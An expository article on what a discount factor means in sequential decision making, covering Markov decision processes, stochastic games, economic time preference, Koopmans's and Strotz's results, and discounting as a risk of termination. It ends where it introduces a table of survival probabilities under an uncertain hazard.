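# What a Discount Factor Means: Time Preference, Risk of Termination and Fading Memory in Sequential Decision Making

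## The discounted sum and the models that use it

A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 by which a model multiplies a reward once for every step that separates the reward from the present. Write the factor as β. A reward r that arrives now counts as r, the same reward one step later counts as βr, and two steps later as β²r. If r_k is the reward at step k, and the present is step 1, the whole stream is worth

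r_1 + βr_2 + β²r_3 + … = Σ β^(k−1) r_k.

This sum is called the discounted payoff. Economists, control engineers and game theorists use it, as do researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program uses rewards to learn how to act.

β has two main readings. It can measure impatience, so that a reward counts for less simply because it comes later, or it can be the probability that the process survives from one step to the next, so that a later reward counts for less because it may never arrive. Rewards can also lose value after they arrive, but β does not cover this loss. *Discounting the Past* (Dohmen and Trivedi, 2021) keeps β for the future and adds a retention factor μ, the share of a reward's value that remains one step after the agent receives it.

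The symbols differ from field to field. Most reinforcement-learning papers write γ for β, while Dohmen and Trivedi write λ for β and γ for μ. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, writes λ for 1 − β, so a small λ means a patient player.

Suppose the reward is 1 at every step forever, and let W be the discounted value of that stream. After the first reward, the same stream remains, one step later, so W = 1 + βW, which gives W = 1/(1 − β). The stream is worth 10 at β = 0.9 and 100 at β = 0.99. The quantity 1/(1 − β) recurs throughout the subject and is often called the effective horizon, though later rewards still count. At β = 0.9, the first ten steps carry about 65 per cent of the total weight and the first 22 carry about 90 per cent.

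### One decision-maker

The standard model of an agent that acts step by step under uncertainty is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after the agent acts. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

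Dohmen and Trivedi (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Depreciating Assets*, give the example of a used-car dealership whose buyer chooses between two distant markets. Each day at a market, the buyer finds a suitable car with some probability and otherwise waits another day. They leave the quantities as symbols, and their cars lose value in stock. Suppose for now that cars keep their value, that the journey out takes a day and earns nothing, and that the buyer is back at the dealership the day after a purchase. In market 1, the buyer always finds a car on the first day, worth 8 (in thousands of dollars). In market 2, the cars are worth 13, but the buyer has only a 50% chance of finding one each day. There are three states (dealership, market 1, market 2), and the only decision is where to go from the dealership.

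A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the current state or the history so far. A stationary policy uses only the current state. "Always go to market 2" is stationary, but "alternate between the markets" is not, because the buyer has to remember the last trip. The value of a policy from a state is the expected discounted payoff from following it from that state, and the value of the state, V(s), is the highest value that any policy can achieve from there.

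Listing every policy and comparing them would be hopeless, since there are infinitely many that depend on history. The optimality equation avoids the search:

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + β E V(s′)].

Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over where the process may go. The best an agent can do from s is to pick the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of what follows. For the dealership at β = 0.9, with d for the dealership and 1 and 2 for the markets, the equation becomes three lines:

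- V(d) = max of 0.9 V(1) and 0.9 V(2)
- V(1) = 8 + 0.9 V(d)
- V(2) = 6.5 + 0.9 [½V(d) + ½V(2)]

The 6.5 is half of 13, since a day in market 2 produces a car half the time. The solution is V(d) ≈ 40.3, V(1) ≈ 44.3 and V(2) ≈ 44.8, so the buyer should go to market 2. At β = 0.5 the buyer should go to market 1 instead, because always using market 1 is worth about 5.33 starting from the dealership, while always using market 2 is worth 5.20. The two policies tie at exactly β = 0.6.

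This model always has an optimal policy that is stationary. When the process returns to the dealership after forty days, the weights on all later rewards are the original weights multiplied by β^40. Their ratios are unchanged, so the buyer faces the same problem as at the start.

### Two players

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, added a second player to this kind of model. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call the result the first general dynamic model of a game. In each state, both players choose an action at the same time, and the pair of actions determines the payment and the probabilities of the next state. In the zero-sum version, one player gains what the other loses. If one player has only a single action available in every state, the game reduces to a Markov decision process.

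The optimality equation keeps its form, except that the value of a one-shot game replaces the maximum over actions. The payoff in this game combines the immediate payment with the discounted value of the next state. In Renault's first example, player 1 chooses Top or Bottom and player 2 chooses Left or Right. If they choose Top and Left, player 1 receives nothing and they play again. Top and Right, or Bottom and Left, gives player 1 a payment of 1 at every step for ever. Bottom and Right gives player 1 nothing for ever.

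Player 1 has to randomise because no fixed choice is safe. Renault finds that the game's value to player 1 is 1/(1 + √(1 − β)), or about 0.76 at β = 0.9, when payoffs are scaled so that a constant payoff of 1 has value 1. The optimal policy is still stationary. At β = 0.9, player 1 plays Top in the opening state with probability of about 0.76, equal to the game's value, however many rounds have passed.

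Not every stochastic game is zero-sum. In a two-state example in *Uptake of Diagnostic Tests by Livestock Farmers*, both players receive 4 if each makes the first choice in the first state, and the game then stays in that state with certainty. If both always make that choice, each receives 4 a year forever, which has a discounted value of 4/(1 − β), or 40 at β = 0.9.

Shapley's games end with probability 1, and they relate to discounting if β is read as a survival probability. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* deals with play that never stops.

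### The average payoff

Without discounting, the plain sum of an endless stream of positive rewards usually grows without limit, and two infinite totals give no basis for choosing between policies. The usual remedy is the average payoff, the long-run mean reward per step:

lim (1/n)(r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n) as n → ∞.

Where the mean keeps oscillating and has no limit, authors commonly take the lowest level to which it keeps returning.

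The average payoff and the discounted payoff are closely related. The weights (1 − β)β^(k−1) add up to 1, so (1 − β) times the discounted payoff is itself an average of the rewards, one that leans towards the early steps. As β rises towards 1 the lean disappears. In a model with finitely many states and actions,

lim (1 − β)V_β(s) = V_avg(s) as β → 1,

where V_β is the best discounted value and V_avg the best average payoff. The dealership gives a check. A trip to market 1 takes two days and brings in 8, which is 4 a day. A trip to market 2 takes three days on average and brings in 13, or about 4.33 a day. At β = 0.99 the discounted values of the two policies, multiplied by 1 − β, are 3.98 and 4.30.

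For a single decision-maker, the statistician David Blackwell proved a stronger result in 1962, that some policy is optimal for every β above a threshold (0.6 in the dealership). Renault's short proof uses the fact that the value of any fixed stationary policy is a ratio of two polynomials in β. Two such ratios either coincide or cross finitely many times, and a finite model has only finitely many stationary policies that do not randomise, so the ranking of these policies no longer changes once β is above the last crossing.

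With two players, the values still converge. Gimbert and Zielonka credit Bewley and Kohlberg with proving that the limit exists, and Mertens and Neyman with proving that it equals the value of the average-payoff game. But positive results on such limits are scarce for games with infinitely many states, according to *Random Zero-Sum Dynamic Games on Infinite Directed Graphs*.

No finite stretch of rewards affects the average payoff. A stream that pays 1,000 once and then nothing has the same average as a stream that never pays. Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes*, consider this a serious practical defect and illustrate it with a model of energy storage. An operator can buy energy at a price of 2 or sell it at a price of 1. An operator who starts with a full store could sell the contents once and earn about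 one unit, but this adds nothing to the average over an endless future, so the average gives no reason to prefer selling to holding. With any β below 1, the sale still increases the discounted sum.

### When two objectives lead to the same behaviour

Suppose someone multiplies every reward in a model by the same positive constant c, perhaps by restating dollars as cents. Each term of the discounted sum then carries a factor c, which comes out in front:

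Σ β^(k−1) c r_k = c Σ β^(k−1) r_k.

Averaging over chance events preserves the constant c, so the value of every policy changes from v to cv. The ranking of policies, and therefore the best policy, stays the same. The constant has to be positive, since a negative one would reverse the ranking, and it has to be the same for all states, actions and dates. Doubling only the price of cars from market 1 would create a different problem.

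Two objectives are policy-equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. An optimal agent then behaves identically under both. For example, Renault multiplies the discounted sum by 1 − β, which rescales every value (10 becomes 1 when β = 0.9) but changes no decision.

Two discount factors can give the same best policy without being policy-equivalent. In the dealership model, the best policy at both β = 0.7 and β = 0.9 is to use market 2 on every trip. But the ranking of two inferior policies depends on β. Policy A uses market 1 for the first trip and market 2 ever after, while policy B uses market 2 for the first trip and market 1 ever after. At β = 0.7, A is worth 11.10 and B is worth 11.14, so B is better. At β = 0.9, A is worth 39.9 and B is worth 38.5, so A is better. Adding a third market could easily make the best policy differ too.

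Adding a constant b to every reward does not change how policies rank in a process that never ends, because it raises the value of every policy by b/(1 − β). If the agent's actions can end the process, the ranking can change, because a positive b favours policies that keep the process going.

### Discount factors in the problem and in the method

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) distinguishes two ways in which β can enter a model. Discounting is inherent when β describes something in the situation, such as an interest rate or the chance that an engine fails. If interest is 5 per cent per step, β is 1/1.05, or about 0.952, and a modeller who uses 0.8 has the interest rate wrong. Discounting is artificial when β describes nothing in the situation and the modeller adds it as part of the solution method.

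Modellers use a discount factor β below 1 partly to keep the sum of rewards finite. If no reward exceeds r_max in size, no policy can be worth more than r_max/(1 − β). Discounting also helps with computation. A standard way to solve the optimality equation is to guess the values, put them into the right-hand side, take the result as the next guess and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most β. At β = 0.9, 44 rounds are enough to cut the error to a hundredth of its starting size. At β = 0.99, the same guarantee takes 459 rounds, and at β = 1 there is no such guarantee. Modellers also use a β close to 1 as a stand-in for the average payoff, and a lower β can guard against estimation error when learning from limited data.

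An artificial β is hard to choose. Dewanto and Gallagher ran Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, on a grid-navigation task with various discount factors. Above a threshold of about 0.83, the policy that was optimal under discounting also had the best average payoff. Lower factors led to worse policies, and higher ones slowed learning. The threshold also changed with the number of states and the size of the rewards, even within one family of tasks, so a value that works in one model is a poor guide to the next.

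Reinhardt and colleagues object to treating β as a device for keeping sums finite, because this does not explain what β means. They prefer to read it as a rough model of how long a process will last. Their objection is fair for a plant that will one day close, and their reading gives the engineer a way to set β. But it does not fit a programmer who wants the highest total score in a game of fixed length and trains with β = 0.99 because training is then more stable. The programmer does not believe that the game stops with probability 0.01 at each move.

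Dewanto and Gallagher point out that reinforcement-learning researchers usually evaluate a trained agent by its undiscounted total over the last several runs, even when they trained it to maximise a discounted sum. The same policy need not be best for both objectives.

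## Discounting as time preference

When β measures impatience, it represents what economists call time preference. An agent with β = 0.9 would give up a benefit of 10 one step later for any benefit above 9 immediately, even if the later benefit is certain and the agent would enjoy it just as much when it came.

### Samuelson's formula

The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced the formula in 1937, in a five-page article called *A Note on Measurement of Utility*. Utility is a number for how much a person values what they consume. Samuelson supposed that a person judges a consumption plan c_0, c_1, c_2, … by the sum

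u(c_0) + βu(c_1) + β²u(c_2) + …, with β = 1/(1 + ρ).

Here u(c) is the utility of consuming c, which corresponds to the reward in a decision process, and ρ is the rate of time preference, about 11 per cent per step at β = 0.9. Fiévet (2022), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that choice over time was not Samuelson's main interest and that he needed the discounted sum mostly to determine a unique measure of utility.

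Earlier economists had given a richer account of why people save or spend. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces it back to John Rae, who wrote in 1834 that self-restraint and the wish to leave something to one's heirs encourage saving, while the uncertainty of life and the appeal of immediate pleasure discourage it. Samuelson compressed these motives into ρ. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of discounted utilities, and he disavowed any link between his utility and welfare. Other economists adopted the formula anyway, although nobody had tested it. Frederick and colleagues attribute this to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest.

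### Impatience, other reasons for haste, and the interest rate

A person who takes $100 today over $110 in a year may be impatient. But they may also doubt that the payer will keep the promise, expect to be richer next year and have less use for the money, or know of an investment that returns 12 per cent. Frederick and colleagues therefore use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence and "time preference" only for the preference for immediate over delayed utility, which a single choice between two sums of money cannot isolate.

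The interest rate causes the most confusion because it and time preference use the same arithmetic, and any discount factor β corresponds to a rate of (1 − β)/β. But the market rate reflects what money can earn. If a bank pays 5 per cent, even a person with no impatience will choose $100 today over $104 next year.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, warned against running the two together. Someone who can save and borrow at rate r has the best spending plan when

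1/(1 + r) = β u′(c_1)/u′(c_0),

where u′(c) is the value of one more dollar to a person already spending c. Suppose that value is 1/c, so that an extra dollar means half as much to someone who spends twice as much. The condition becomes c_1/c_0 = β(1 + r). At 5 per cent interest, a person with β = 1 raises spending by 5 per cent a year, a person with β = 1/1.05 keeps it level, and a person with β = 0.9 lets it fall by 5.5 per cent. All three nevertheless value an extra dollar next year at 1/1.05 of a dollar today. Their impatience affects how they spread their spending, but not the rate at which they trade small sums.

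Studies that try to measure ρ from choices about money find rates that vary with the delay and the size of the sum, whereas an agent with one β would give the same rate every time. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much they would want later in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which Frederick and colleagues convert to annual rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. Thaler's subjects were on average indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year, a rate of 139 per cent, and between $3,000 now and $4,000 in a year, a rate of 29 per cent. Some of the fall with delay may come from how researchers ask the question. Daniel Read found in 2001 that people discounted more in total over two years when the period was divided into three eight-month intervals than when it was treated as a whole, and that the rate was roughly the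 same in each interval.

### Koopmans's axioms

Samuelson assumed the discounted sum. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, derived it from conditions on how a person ranks endless consumption plans, and showed that simple conditions of this kind imply impatience. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, restate the central ones:

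- **Sensitivity.** What happens at the first step matters in at least some comparison.
- **Separability.** If two plans differ only today and tomorrow, the choice between them does not depend on what they have in common afterwards.
- **Stationarity.** If two plans start with the same consumption, the person ranks them the same way after dropping that first step and moving everything else one step earlier.

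Stationarity here is a property of preferences, unrelated to whether a policy is stationary. The theorem also requires that the person can rank all the plans consistently, without sudden jumps, and gives little weight to a sufficiently distant future.

Exponential weights follow from separability and stationarity. Separability covers steps 1 and 2, and stationarity extends it to steps 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and so on. A standard theorem then gives the ranking as a sum v_1(x_1) + v_2(x_2) + v_3(x_3) + …, where the function may differ from step to step. When plans share the same first step, stationarity requires the remaining steps to be ranked as if they began at step 1. If x_1, x_2, … now denote those remaining steps, v_2(x_1) + v_3(x_2) + … must give the same ranking as v_1(x_1) + v_2(x_2) + …. Two such sums with the same ranking can differ only by added constants and one common multiplier, β.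 Apart from constants, v_2 is therefore β times v_1, v_3 is β times v_2, and the weights are 1, β, β² and so on.

β must be below 1. To see why, suppose it is 1 and compare two plans: a bad day today followed by good days for ever, and slightly less good days for ever. The first plan is worse today but slightly better on every later day, and without discounting these small gains eventually outweigh any loss today. If the loss is 100 and the daily gain is 0.01, the first plan is ahead after 10,000 days. This holds however small the gain is, so by continuity the first plan must be at least as good as good days for ever. But it is worse than that today and no better on any later day, so a person who is sensitive to today must rank it lower. The contradiction disappears only if gains count for less the later they come, and a β above 1 makes them count for more.

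The axioms do not restrict β any further, so 0.5 and 0.999 both satisfy them. Bleichrodt and colleagues also found a technical flaw in Koopmans's original analysis, which unintentionally implied upper and lower limits on utility. They fixed it by restricting the plans that the theorem covers, while keeping the intuitive conditions.

It is less clear whether anyone should accept those conditions. Separability implies that a choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight does not depend on tomorrow's booking, and Koopmans conceded that such independence was not very realistic. Stationarity has a similar weakness. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender describes a diner who prefers the sequence fish, vegetables, fish to vegetables, fish, vegetables, but dislikes having fish twice in a row. Adding a fish dinner before both sequences may reverse this preference,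 which does not seem irrational.

Koopmans's plans contain no uncertainty. Epstein (1983) extended the postulates to plans with random outcomes. *Time discounting under uncertainty* (Bastianello and Faro, 2019) extended them to a setting in which the agent's probabilities are inferred from its choices, and showed that a stronger form of stationarity characterises discounted expected utility in that setting. The condition that fixes how the agent treats delay therefore also constrains how it treats risk, and someone who rejects stationarity for the diner's reason loses that constraint as well as a convenient set of time weights.

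### Why other weights lead to broken plans

A person who discounts hyperbolically might give a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + 0.2t). Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, they compare 100/7 ≈ 14.3 with 110/7.2 ≈ 15.3 and choose the $110. Thirty days later, the choice is between $100 now and $110 tomorrow. The $110 is then worth 110/1.2 ≈ 91.7 to them, so they take the $100. Their preference switches when the earlier payment is five days away, even though they have learned nothing new and their discount function has not changed.

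An exponential discounter with a daily factor β, choosing between a payment of 100 and a payment of 110 one day later, waits if 110β is more than 100, that is, if β is above about 0.909. The delay before the first payment doesn't affect the choice, because it discounts both payments by the same factor.

Strotz posed the problem for someone who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time. Suppose the stock is 110 units, to be consumed over three days with hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and, as before, an extra unit is worth 1/c on a day when consumption is c. The best plan is to consume 60, 30 and 20 units, in proportion to the weights. On the second day, 50 units are left and the weights on the two remaining days are 1 and 1/2, so the person now wants to consume 33.3 and 16.7 instead of 30 and 20. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, they would have planned to split what was left after the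 first day two to one, and would still want to on the second day.

Strotz proved that exponential weights are the only ones that never lead a person to revise a plan merely because time has passed. Let w(d) be the weight at a delay of d steps, with w(0) = 1. Today, the relative weight of the dates d and d + 1 steps away is w(d + 1)/w(d). One step later, it is w(d)/w(d − 1) for the same two dates. The person keeps to every plan only if these ratios are equal for every d ≥ 1. If their common value is β, then w(d) = β^d.

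A person who does not foresee that they will want to change their plan keeps revising it, usually towards spending more now. Strotz calls such people spendthrifts. A person who does foresee this can restrict their own later choices. Strotz, for example, had his university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest. If they have no way to restrict those choices, they can choose the best plan among those they will carry out.

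The proof applies only if the weights depend on delay. Strotz gives the example of champagne on 26 September, where the weight may depend on the date instead. If the date matters to him because it is his birthday, the weight stays the same as the day approaches, and he has no reason to change his plan. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) distinguishes three conditions. Stationarity means that, for choices made on the same day, delaying both rewards equally does not change which one the person prefers. Time consistency means that the person's ranking of two dated rewards does not change as the dates approach. Time invariance means that the calendar date makes no difference, so someone who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow will have the same preference next month. Halevy shows that any two of these conditions imply the third. Millner and Heal (2018) stress that time consistency alone implies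 neither of the others, as the birthday example shows.

Most experiments on preference reversals ask all their questions in a single session, which tests stationarity. Someone who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, and $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, has not yet broken any plan. Halevy questioned the same subjects again later. At least half were time consistent, but only three-quarters of the consistent subjects made stationary choices, and about half of the inconsistent subjects had stationary preferences. Hyperbolic choices in one session are therefore weak evidence that a person will abandon their plans. Hyperbolic weights can also come from uncertainty about a hazard rather than from taste.

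Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that a properly forward-looking agent cares about its overall well-being in every future period, including what it will then be looking forward to, and that such an agent is necessarily time inconsistent. Suppose well-being today is today's utility plus a times tomorrow's well-being, a² times the next day's well-being, and so on. Tomorrow's well-being already includes a share of the next day's utility, so the next day's utility counts twice in today's well-being. The resulting weights on utility are 1, a, 2a², 4a³ and so on. At a = 0.45 these are 1, 0.45, 0.405 and 0.3645. The first step cuts the weight by more than half and each later step by only a tenth, so the agent takes 100 now over 120 at the next step but plans to wait for the 120 if both are one step further off. If the agent instead counts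 only tomorrow's well-being, the weights are exponential and the agent is time consistent.

### A discount that depends on state and action

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, takes up Koopmans's project for an agent that acts in an uncertain environment. The agent ranks prospects, each of which is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there, and lotteries over prospects. Pitis assumes that this ranking does not depend on the time or on earlier history, and adds seven axioms:

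1. Asymmetry: the agent never prefers each of two options to the other.
2. Negative transitivity: if p is not better than q, and q is not better than r, then p is not better than r.
3. Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
4. Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixtures of p and r are better than q and others are worse.
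5. Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: two policies that produce the same process from a state are equally good there.
6. Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks the policies that could follow an action in the same way before and after taking it.
7. Horizon continuity: following a policy for n steps and then switching to another approaches the value of never switching as n grows.

The first four are the usual axioms of expected utility. They give each prospect a utility U, which is unique up to its scale and an added constant. Dynamic consistency then does the work that stationarity did for Koopmans. Before the agent takes action a in state s, U ranks the policies that could follow. Afterwards, the expected utility from the next state s′ ranks the same policies in the same order. The two measures can therefore differ only by a constant and a positive multiplier:

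U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)].

Here Π is the policy that follows, the constant R is the reward and the multiplier Γ is the discount. Koopmans obtained a single multiplier because moving a plan one step earlier is the same operation everywhere. Pitis's axioms allow Γ to vary between states and actions. The buyer for the used-car dealership could apply a factor of 0.95 to a day on the road and 0.8 to a day of waiting at a market without ever breaking a plan. Strotz's objection does not apply because these factors depend on what the buyer is doing, not on how far it is from today.

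Γ can exceed 1 at some steps, provided that the future is still discounted in the long run. Epstein had ruled this out because repeatedly placing such a step in front of a fixed future makes the utility grow without bound. Pitis replies that the agent need not rank futures that can never occur, such as a chess game in which a player repeats the same pawn move forever. This reply is convincing where the environment prevents the repetition, and the seventh axiom covers the cases where it does not.

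To show that a fixed discount factor can fail, Pitis imagines an agent that walks for ever along one of three paths on a cliff. The low path has utility 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50, and the agent can jump down but not climb back up. Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes that include jumps. With one state for each path and β = 0.9, the rewards that fit the best routes make staying on the high path worth −30 and staying on the middle path worth −20. This reverses the order of the two paths, and no other fixed β below 1 corrects it.

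For any β below 1, however, exactly one set of rewards reproduces the agent's best policy and its optimal values. These rewards are enough for an agent that always finds the best policy. But they are not policy-equivalent to the original preferences, because they can rank inferior policies in the wrong order. This matters for an agent that falls short of the optimum, since it has to choose among inferior policies.

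### Is mere delay a reason to care less?

Many philosophers and most economists before Samuelson regarded impatience as a mistake. Henry Sidgwick held in 1874 that people should care as much about their feelings next year as about their feelings in the next minute, if they could be equally sure of both. He therefore objected only to pure time preference, not to discounting for uncertainty. Frank Ramsey, in 1928, blamed discounting on a "weakness of imagination". John Rawls later wrote that an event's being earlier or later is not in itself a rational reason to care about it more or less. Callender, who collects these passages, calls the underlying idea non-arbitrariness, meaning that a position in time is no more a reason to value something than a position in space.

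One reply is that an agent without impatience would never consume anything, but Frederick and colleagues point out that this requires an endless life and a utility that rises roughly in proportion to consumption. Under those conditions, if a stock of goods grows by 5 per cent a step and every step counts equally, waiting one more step is always better. A person who expects to die, or who gets less from the hundredth meal than from the first, will eat something now. The difficulty is more serious for a society that plans for endless generations. Strotz observed that Ramsey's equal weights make no sense for dividing a limited stock among infinitely many people, because every equal share is zero.

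Callender builds what he considers the best case for exponential discounting but ultimately rejects it. Time consistency protects people from others who could exploit their preference reversals, non-arbitrariness supports time invariance, and consistency and invariance together imply stationarity. This argument supports the exponential form but not a β below 1, because an agent with β = 1 is also consistent and invariant. Rawls's principle, applied to delays as well as dates, permits only β = 1.

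The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the strongest defence of caring less about one's own future. He denied that a single enduring self owns all of a person's future experiences. In his view, hopes, plans, loves and ideals connect a person to their later self, and fewer of these survive as time passes. These connections are what matters, he argued, so when they weaken "it cannot be irrational to care less". This largely concedes Sidgwick's point, because the reason for discounting is lost connection, not delay. The argument also does not support a constant β. A religious conversion next spring might break more connections than the following twenty years, and a person whose ideals hardly change would have little reason to discount at all.

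Shane Frederick tested whether people who feel less similar to their future selves discount the future more. He asked respondents what sum in five years would be as good as $100 tomorrow, and how similar they felt to themselves five years earlier and five years ahead. He found no relation between the answers. This does not refute Parfit, who was arguing about what is rational, but it does count against explaining people's actual discount rates by their sense of a changing self.

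## Discounting as a risk of termination

In the games that Shapley introduced in 1953, play stops with some positive probability at every step, and the players simply add up the payments until then. They need not be impatient. The stopping probability can depend on the current state and on both players' moves. *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, derives a limit on the expected total from two numbers: M, the largest payment in absolute size, and s, the smallest stopping probability anywhere in the game. Play reaches the second step with probability at most 1 − s, the third with probability at most (1 − s)², and so on, so the expected total is at most

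M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + … = M/s.

If no payment exceeds 8 and the stopping probability is never below 0.1, the expected total payment is at most 80. Discounting an endless stream of such payments at β = 0.9 gives the same upper bound, because a constant stopping probability of 0.1 gives each payment the same weight as that discount factor.

### From a chance of stopping to a discounted sum

Suppose a process stops after each step with probability 1 − β, whatever has happened so far. Let N be the last step it completes. The first step is certain. The process reaches step 2 if it survives once, which has probability β, and step 3 if it survives twice, which has probability β². In general,

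P(N ≥ k) = β^(k−1).

The undiscounted total is r_1 + r_2 + … + r_N. Another way to write it is to take the whole endless stream and multiply each r_k by 1 if the process reaches step k and by 0 if it does not. On average, this multiplier equals the probability of reaching step k, so

E[r_1 + … + r_N] = Σ P(N ≥ k) r_k = Σ β^(k−1) r_k.

The right-hand side is the discounted payoff. If the rewards are random, their expected values replace r_k, provided the stop is independent of the states and actions. In the used-car dealership example, the best policy was worth about 40.3 at β = 0.9. This is also the expected undiscounted total value of the cars the buyer brings back if the dealership has a 10 per cent chance of closing each night.

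The same result follows from adding a state to the Markov decision process. Call the new state "closed". It pays nothing and the process never leaves it, which makes it an absorbing state. From every other state, each action now leads to "closed" with probability 1 − β, and the old transition probabilities all shrink by the factor β. Without any discounting, the optimality equation in the enlarged model is

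V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + β E V(s′) + (1 − β) × 0],

where E averages over the old transitions. This is the discounted equation from the original model. The two models are policy-equivalent, and every policy even has the same value in both. A fixed payment on closing, such as scrap value, would not change the ranking, because every run closes exactly once and the payment counts the same whenever it arrives.

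The equality holds only for expected totals. With a reward of 1 at every step and β = 0.9, the discounted sum is always 10. The total before a random stop also averages 10, but half of all runs end by the seventh step, and only 39 per cent reach a total of 10. An agent that cares about anything other than the expected total, such as one that needs at least 10 to pay a debt, has a reason to treat the two situations differently.

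### Choosing β from a lifetime

Reinhardt and colleagues use the survival reading to calculate β for an industrial process. A controller acts once an hour, and the engineers give the process a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years contain 175,200 hours, so

β^175,200 = 0.7, which gives β ≈ 0.999998.

The chance of stopping in any one hour is about 0.000002. The expected lifetime, 1/(1 − β), is about 491,000 hours, or 56 years. This is much longer than 20 years because a constant risk leaves some processes running for a very long time. An engineer who picks β = 0.99 for the same hourly controller assumes an expected lifetime of 100 hours and an 18 per cent chance of surviving the first week.

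Reinhardt and colleagues conclude that long-lived engineering applications need discount factors extremely close to 1. They reach the same conclusion if β represents a financial return instead, because at 5 per cent a year, 1 − β is only about 0.000006 per hour. β also has to change with the length of a step. If the controller acts once a day, the same 20-year estimate gives β ≈ 0.99995.

Under a constant hazard, a plant in its nineteenth year is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Real equipment wears out, and an engineer who knows how its failure rate rises with age can include age in the state and make the stopping probability depend on it.

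### Impatience and mortality together

An agent can be impatient and also face a risk of termination. In 1965, the economist Menahem Yaari brought an uncertain lifetime into the analysis of consumption and saving. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, explains that the risk of death and time preference enter the consumer's objective symmetrically. If δ is the factor for pure time preference and q is the probability of surviving a step, the weight on step k is

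δ^(k−1) × q^(k−1) = (δq)^(k−1).

An observer who sees only how the consumer trades present against future can infer the product δq, but not δ or q separately. A product of 0.9 could come from an impatient consumer who is sure to survive (δ = 0.9, q = 1), a patient one with a 10 per cent risk of death (δ = 1, q = 0.9), or one who is slightly impatient and faces a smaller risk (δ = 0.96, q = 0.9375). All three make the same plans as long as their actions don't affect q.

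### When actions affect survival

Suppose an agent has two actions and can repeat either of them for as long as it survives. The bold action pays 1 per step and lets the agent survive with probability 0.9. The careful action pays 0.8 and lets it survive with probability 0.95. If the agent wants the largest expected total, the value W of each action satisfies

- bold: W = 1 + 0.9W, so W = 10
- careful: W = 0.8 + 0.95W, so W = 16.

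If the process never ends and an agent discounts at 0.9 out of impatience, the bold action is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and the careful one 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. The agent prefers the bold action, since the careful one earns 0.2 less reward per step and has no benefit in return.

Both agents give the bold action the same value, so a modeller who had seen only that action could not tell them apart. They value the careful action differently. For the agent that faces the hazard, each careful step gives 0.2 less reward but raises the chance of continuing by 0.05, which is worthwhile whenever the future is worth more than 4. The future is worth 10 to this agent even if it always takes the bold action.

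A modeller can make the wrong recommendation by building the usual hazard into β and then treating β as fixed. If 0.9 is the survival probability under the bold action, applying it to both actions removes the only advantage of being careful. The modeller can avoid this by keeping survival in the transition probabilities, where each action has its own, and using the discount factor only for impatience. Each action's future value is then multiplied by both its survival probability and the impatience factor δ. With δ = 0.9, the bold action is worth 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3 and the careful one, with a survival probability of 0.95, is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.855) ≈ 5.5, so the agent still chooses the careful action. Below δ ≈ 0.87, it chooses the bold action even though it accounts for the risk.

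In Shapley's games, the players' moves can affect the chance of stopping. A discounted game is the special case in which that chance does not depend on their moves. A survival probability is also one natural interpretation of Pitis's variable multiplier, but only when the multiplier is at most 1.

Because these actions affect when the process ends, shifting both rewards by the same amount can reverse the ranking of the actions. Subtracting 0.7 from each reward leaves 0.3 for the bold action and 0.1 for the careful one. Their values become 3 and 2, so the agent now prefers the bold action. If termination gives zero reward, a step with zero reward is worth the same as a step after termination, so shifting the scale for convenience changes how strongly the agent favours avoiding termination.

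### An unknown hazard

An agent may know that its process has a constant risk of ending without knowing how large that risk is. In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, Sozou (1998) used this uncertainty to explain why people's short-term choices look as if the risk of losing a reward falls with delay.

The calculation is simpler in continuous time. If the hazard is λ per day, the probability of surviving until day t is e^(−λt), and the daily discount factor is β = e^(−λ). A β of 0.9 corresponds to a hazard of about 0.105. Now suppose the agent does not know λ and assigns it an exponential prior with mean k, where k is now a rate instead of a step number. The prior density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k), so low hazards are the most likely and very high ones are possible but rare. The agent's overall chance of surviving until day t is the average of e^(−λt) over this prior:

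s(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt),

with both integrals running from 0 to infinity. An agent with no impatience, which values a reward by its probability of receiving it, therefore discounts hyperbolically. The table gives survival probabilities for three beliefs, all with a mean hazard of 0.1 per day.

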